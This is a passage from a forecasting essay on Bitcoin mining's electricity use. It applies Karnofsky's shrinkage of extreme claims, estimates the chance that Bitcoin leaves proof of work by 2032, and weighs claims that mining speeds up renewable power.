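If the error is always as large as the claim, a more extreme claim should have less influence on the forecast. Karnofsky shows that a claimed effect of X, measured in standard deviations of the prior, shrinks to X ÷ (X² + 1). If the prior's standard deviation is 5%, a claim that AI will halve Bitcoin's consumption is an effect of ten standard deviations, which shrinks to about a tenth of one, or 0.5%. A forecaster should adjust more for a claimed 16% fall than for a claimed 50% fall, unless the larger claim comes with better evidence.

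The prior is the weak point. If similar reactions usually change the total by 10% instead of 5%, the AI claim gets a weight of 28% and an adjusted effect of 4.5%. Karnofsky admits that any particular prior is hard to justify formally, and notes that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed its prior. He also trusted his informal objections more than the formula. For mining, a forecaster could improve the prior by listing past predictions of this kind and recording how large each effect turned out to be.

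Karnofsky's adjustment also protects against a selection problem called the optimizer's curse. Someone who compares many uncertain estimates and picks the highest will usually pick one that is too high, because errors that raise an estimate also make it more likely to be picked. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes Karnofsky's post as an earlier response to this problem, although the post didn't mention it directly. Forecasters face a version of the problem when they choose which second-order effects to include, since the most dramatic predictions attract the most attention.

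#### When leaving effects out is harmless

Omitting a typical small effect makes little difference to the ten-year total. After the adjustment, the AI claim is still uncertain by about 5%. Twenty unrelated effects of that size would together add about 21% uncertainty, but this would widen the 80% range only from 300–2,000 TWh to about 290–2,080 TWh, because most of the uncertainty already comes from the coin's price.

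Leaving out weakly supported effects matters if they mostly push consumption in the same direction. Twenty effects that each lowered consumption by 1.4% would lower the total by about 25%. A forecaster who leaves such effects out should list them with their expected directions. If fifteen of twenty point downwards, a single downward adjustment for all of them is better than none. The list may be biased, though, because people who want mining to shrink look for different effects than people who want it to grow.

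Two claims can also deserve the same probability but different treatment. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* criticises the view that equal probabilities always justify acting with equal confidence. A 16% chance estimated from dozens of similar cases has the same effect on the mean as a 16% chance built from three guesses. But one good survey could move the second figure to 5% or 50%, and would hardly change the first. A company deciding whether to build a power line for miners has more reason to wait for that survey if the probability of its main worry is based on guesses.

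The formula is a poor guide to rare, very large effects because it assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. Under a prior with a typical effect size of 5%, a fall of 99.98% is practically impossible, yet Ethereum's energy use fell by that much in 2022. Predictions of such large effects need a separate scenario instead of a small shift in the average.

### Will Bitcoin abandon proof of work?

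Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which people lock up coins as a deposit and the software picks among them at random to add the next block. Running more computers doesn't improve anyone's chances, so nobody has a reason to use much electricity. The switch shows how far a network's energy use could fall, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Bitcoin will follow.

Ethereum's developers planned for years to leave proof of work. They built a "difficulty bomb" into the software that would eventually make mining impractical, and they ran a proof-of-stake network alongside the old one for nearly two years before the switch in September 2022. Bitcoin has no such plan, and many of its users see proof of work as one of its main attractions. Its miners would also lose more from a switch, because their machines can only mine, while the graphics cards that Ethereum's miners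 used have other uses.

Bitcoin also changes its rules slowly. Inquisitr reports that Bitcoin's last upgrade, five years ago, took three years. Replacing the system for choosing blocks would be a much bigger change. Geoff Kendrick of Standard Chartered thinks Bitcoin's decentralised governance makes coordination harder than on most other blockchains.

Recent fears about encryption give little reason to expect a switch, because they mainly concern digital signatures, which prove that a payment comes from the coins' owner, while mining relies on a hash function. *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jonas Nick of the Bitcoin company Blockstream expects a concrete plan for new signatures in 2027. The proposed signatures also rely on hash functions. The upgrade would let owners move their coins to addresses that resist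 quantum computers, and miners could continue as before.

A debate over new signatures might still open the way to larger changes, so the chance isn't zero. Here is a rough chain for a switch by the start of 2032:

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Futures remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most leading developers come to support leaving proof of work | 5% | 5 |
| Exchanges and holders accept the new rules | 40% | 2 |
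| The switch takes place by the start of 2032 | 50% | 1 |

If the whole network switched at the start of 2032, the ten-year mean would drop from 1,000 to about 537 TWh. A 1% chance of this would lower the overall mean by less than 5 TWh. Even a 10% chance would lower it by only 46 TWh, because most of the uncertain 2030s consumption comes from futures with a high coin price, which remain possible in the other 90% of cases.

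Some users would probably reject a switch and keep the old network running under its original rules. If coins on that network kept a fifth of Bitcoin's value, miners would earn a fifth as much, and consumption after 2032 would fall by about 80% instead of nearly 100%. Miners could also move to Bitcoin Cash, which uses the same hash function, but its mining income would support only about 0.5 TWh a year.

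It is best to leave the central estimate and range unchanged and publish a separate scenario, with a 1% chance of a switch by 2032 and a ten-year mean of about 540 TWh if it happens. The scenario matters most to someone with a large stake in it, such as a company about to sign a 15-year contract to power mining sites.

Ethereum's history suggests that a forecaster would get plenty of warning of a switch. A formal proposal supported by several maintainers of Bitcoin's main software would justify raising the 1% estimate to perhaps 5%. A working proof-of-stake test network with backing from large exchanges would justify a much higher figure. A fall in the coin's price or another environmental campaign would not justify an increase, because both have happened before without leading to a switch.

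### Will mining speed up renewable power?

Supporters argue that miners can buy wind and solar power when nobody else wants it. The extra income would make new plants more profitable, so developers would build more of them. This claim is mainly about emissions, but the new plants could also raise Bitcoin's consumption by making power cheaper for miners.

Most of the favourable evidence consists of models. Paez, writing for the pro-Bitcoin Bitcoin Policy Institute, summarises several of them:

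- Fridgen and colleagues (2021) calculated that a renewable plant combined with a data centre, such as a mining site, could earn more than either would alone.
- Bastian-Pinto and colleagues (2021) found that mining could protect the owners of wind farms against swings in the price of electricity.
- Research by Shan and colleagues (2019) and Eid and colleagues (2021) suggested that miners could use 51 to 80% of the solar power that California's grid couldn't take, and earn solar companies an extra $5.6 million to $48.1 million.
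- Hallinan and colleagues (2023) modelled small solar grids in six places and found that mining often made them a better investment, though not everywhere.

These studies show that mining could help pay for renewable plants under certain conditions. They don't count plants that developers built because of mining, which direct evidence would require. Research on the Texas grid, which Paez also cites, found that miners can help keep the grid stable under certain conditions, but that is a different benefit.

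On the other side, Chamanara and colleagues (2023) at the United Nations University concluded that mining damages the environment and harms developing economies, and urged Bitcoin to move to proof of stake. Paez argues that they applied data from 2020 and 2021 to later years, even though Cambridge had stopped updating its map of mining locations, and that they judged an electricity user by environmental factors designed for electricity producers. These are serious objections to their estimate of mining's footprint, but even an accurate estimate wouldn't settle whether mining speeds up renewables, because it measures the power that miners use and not the plants that exist because of them.

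Cost is another reason for doubt. Surplus wind and solar power is available for only part of the day, so a machine that relies on it has less output over which to spread its cost. If a machine ran for a fifth of the time and lasted the same number of years, miners' costs other than electricity would rise from $27 to about $135 per MWh. At VanEck's July hashprice, an S21 XP earned about $94 for each MWh it used, so a new machine running only on surplus power would have lost money even with free electricity. Miners can avoid this by using old, cheap machines, or by buying ordinary power for the rest of the day, but then much of their electricity no longer comes from the surplus.

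Cambridge's preliminary results may support the claim less than they appear to. According to TheEnergyMag, the share of miners' power from low-carbon sources, including nuclear, rose from 52.4% in June 2024 to 59.4% in December 2025. Miners' annual use of low-carbon power rose by about 41 TWh over that period, but their annual use of fossil power also rose, by about 11 TWh. Some of the shift came from better survey coverage in countries with a lot of hydropower, such as Ethiopia. Ethiopian miners use power from a dam that the government built for other reasons, and if other customers would have used that power, they may burn more fossil fuel instead.

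The effect on the consumption forecast is close to zero. If new renewable plants cut the price of power by $20 per MWh for a tenth of the world's miners, the average price would fall by $2, and consumption would rise by about 2.7%, or 20 TWh from 2029 to 2036. Even a 20% chance of that adds only 4 TWh to the forecast.

The claim matters more for emissions. Cambridge's preliminary figures for December 2025 imply about 0.25 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per MWh, so the mean forecast of 1,000 TWh would produce about 250 million tonnes. If emissions per MWh kept falling at the pace of the previous 18 months, the total would be about 155 million tonnes. A forecaster should show both figures, because nobody knows how much of the recent drop is real and how much comes from the change in the survey. Neither figure includes emissions that mining avoids or causes elsewhere on the grid.

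To upgrade the claim, researchers would need to check whether developers built more wind and solar plants in places where miners arrived than in similar places where they didn't. Records of loans that banks approved because a miner had agreed to buy the power would also help, especially if the same banks had rejected similar projects without such a buyer. If those plants stayed open after the miners left, that would show mining had added lasting renewable capacity.
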